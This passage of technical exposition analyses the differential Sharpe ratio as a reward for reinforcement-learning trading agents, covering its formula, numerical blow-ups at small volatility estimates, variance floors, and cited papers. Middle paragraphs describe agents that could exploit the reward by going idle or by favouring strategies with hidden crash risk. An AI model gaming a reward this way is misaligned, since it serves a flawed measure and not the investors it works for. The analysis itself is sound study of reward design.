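$A$ and $B$ are the running averages of the return and of its square before the newest return arrives, $\Delta A = R_t - A$, and $\Delta B = R_t^2 - B$. The estimated volatility $\sigma$ is the square root of $B - A^2$, and the formula divides by its cube. Much of this cancels. If $z$ is $\Delta A$ divided by the volatility, and $S$ is the Sharpe ratio so far, then

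$$D_t = z + \tfrac{1}{2}S\,(1 - z^2).$$

The reward becomes extreme when a return is large compared with the estimated volatility, which happens easily at the start of training. If both averages start at zero, the first reward is undefined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) updates the averages by about 1/252 per trading day. At that rate, a first return of 1% gives an estimated volatility of 0.06%. Another gain of 1% would then give a reward of about 8, and a loss of 1% would give −24. Once the estimate reaches a realistic 1%, the same gain and loss give rewards of about 1 and −1.

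An agent that stops trading can bring the problem back. *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) points out that the reward assumes an agent that trades actively and holds something. If the agent holds nothing for 2,500 steps, an estimated volatility of 1% decays to about 0.007%, and the next gain of 1% produces a reward of about 140.

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) sets a minimum for the variance. It also includes the latest return in the volatility before dividing, so a sudden jump also increases the number it is divided by, as in Pop-Art. With an update rate of 1/252, this keeps $z$ between −15.9 and 15.9, however low the minimum is.

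Even an exact Sharpe ratio encourages the agent to take positions with almost no volatility. A portfolio that earns 8% a year with a volatility of 16% has a ratio of 0.5, while one that earns 0.1% with a volatility of 0.01% has a ratio of 10. An investor who can borrow cheaply could scale up the second portfolio until it earned more than the first, but an agent that cannot borrow would earn only 0.1% a year.

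The problem is worse when a real risk has not shown up yet. Suppose a strategy gains 0.1% on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses half its value on the remaining day. Its true yearly ratio is about 0.5, no better than the ordinary portfolio's. But in 78% of years the loss does not occur, so the measured volatility is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. The agent would learn to prefer this strategy until the first crash.

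Nobody seems to have published a test of whether trained agents seek out such hidden risks. The experiments compare rewards by their financial results. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021), Moody and Saffell found that agents trained on the differential ratio had more consistent results than agents trained to maximise profit. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to train on the exact ratio. This method did significantly better than the differential ratio in the years used for training, but overfitting remained a problem.
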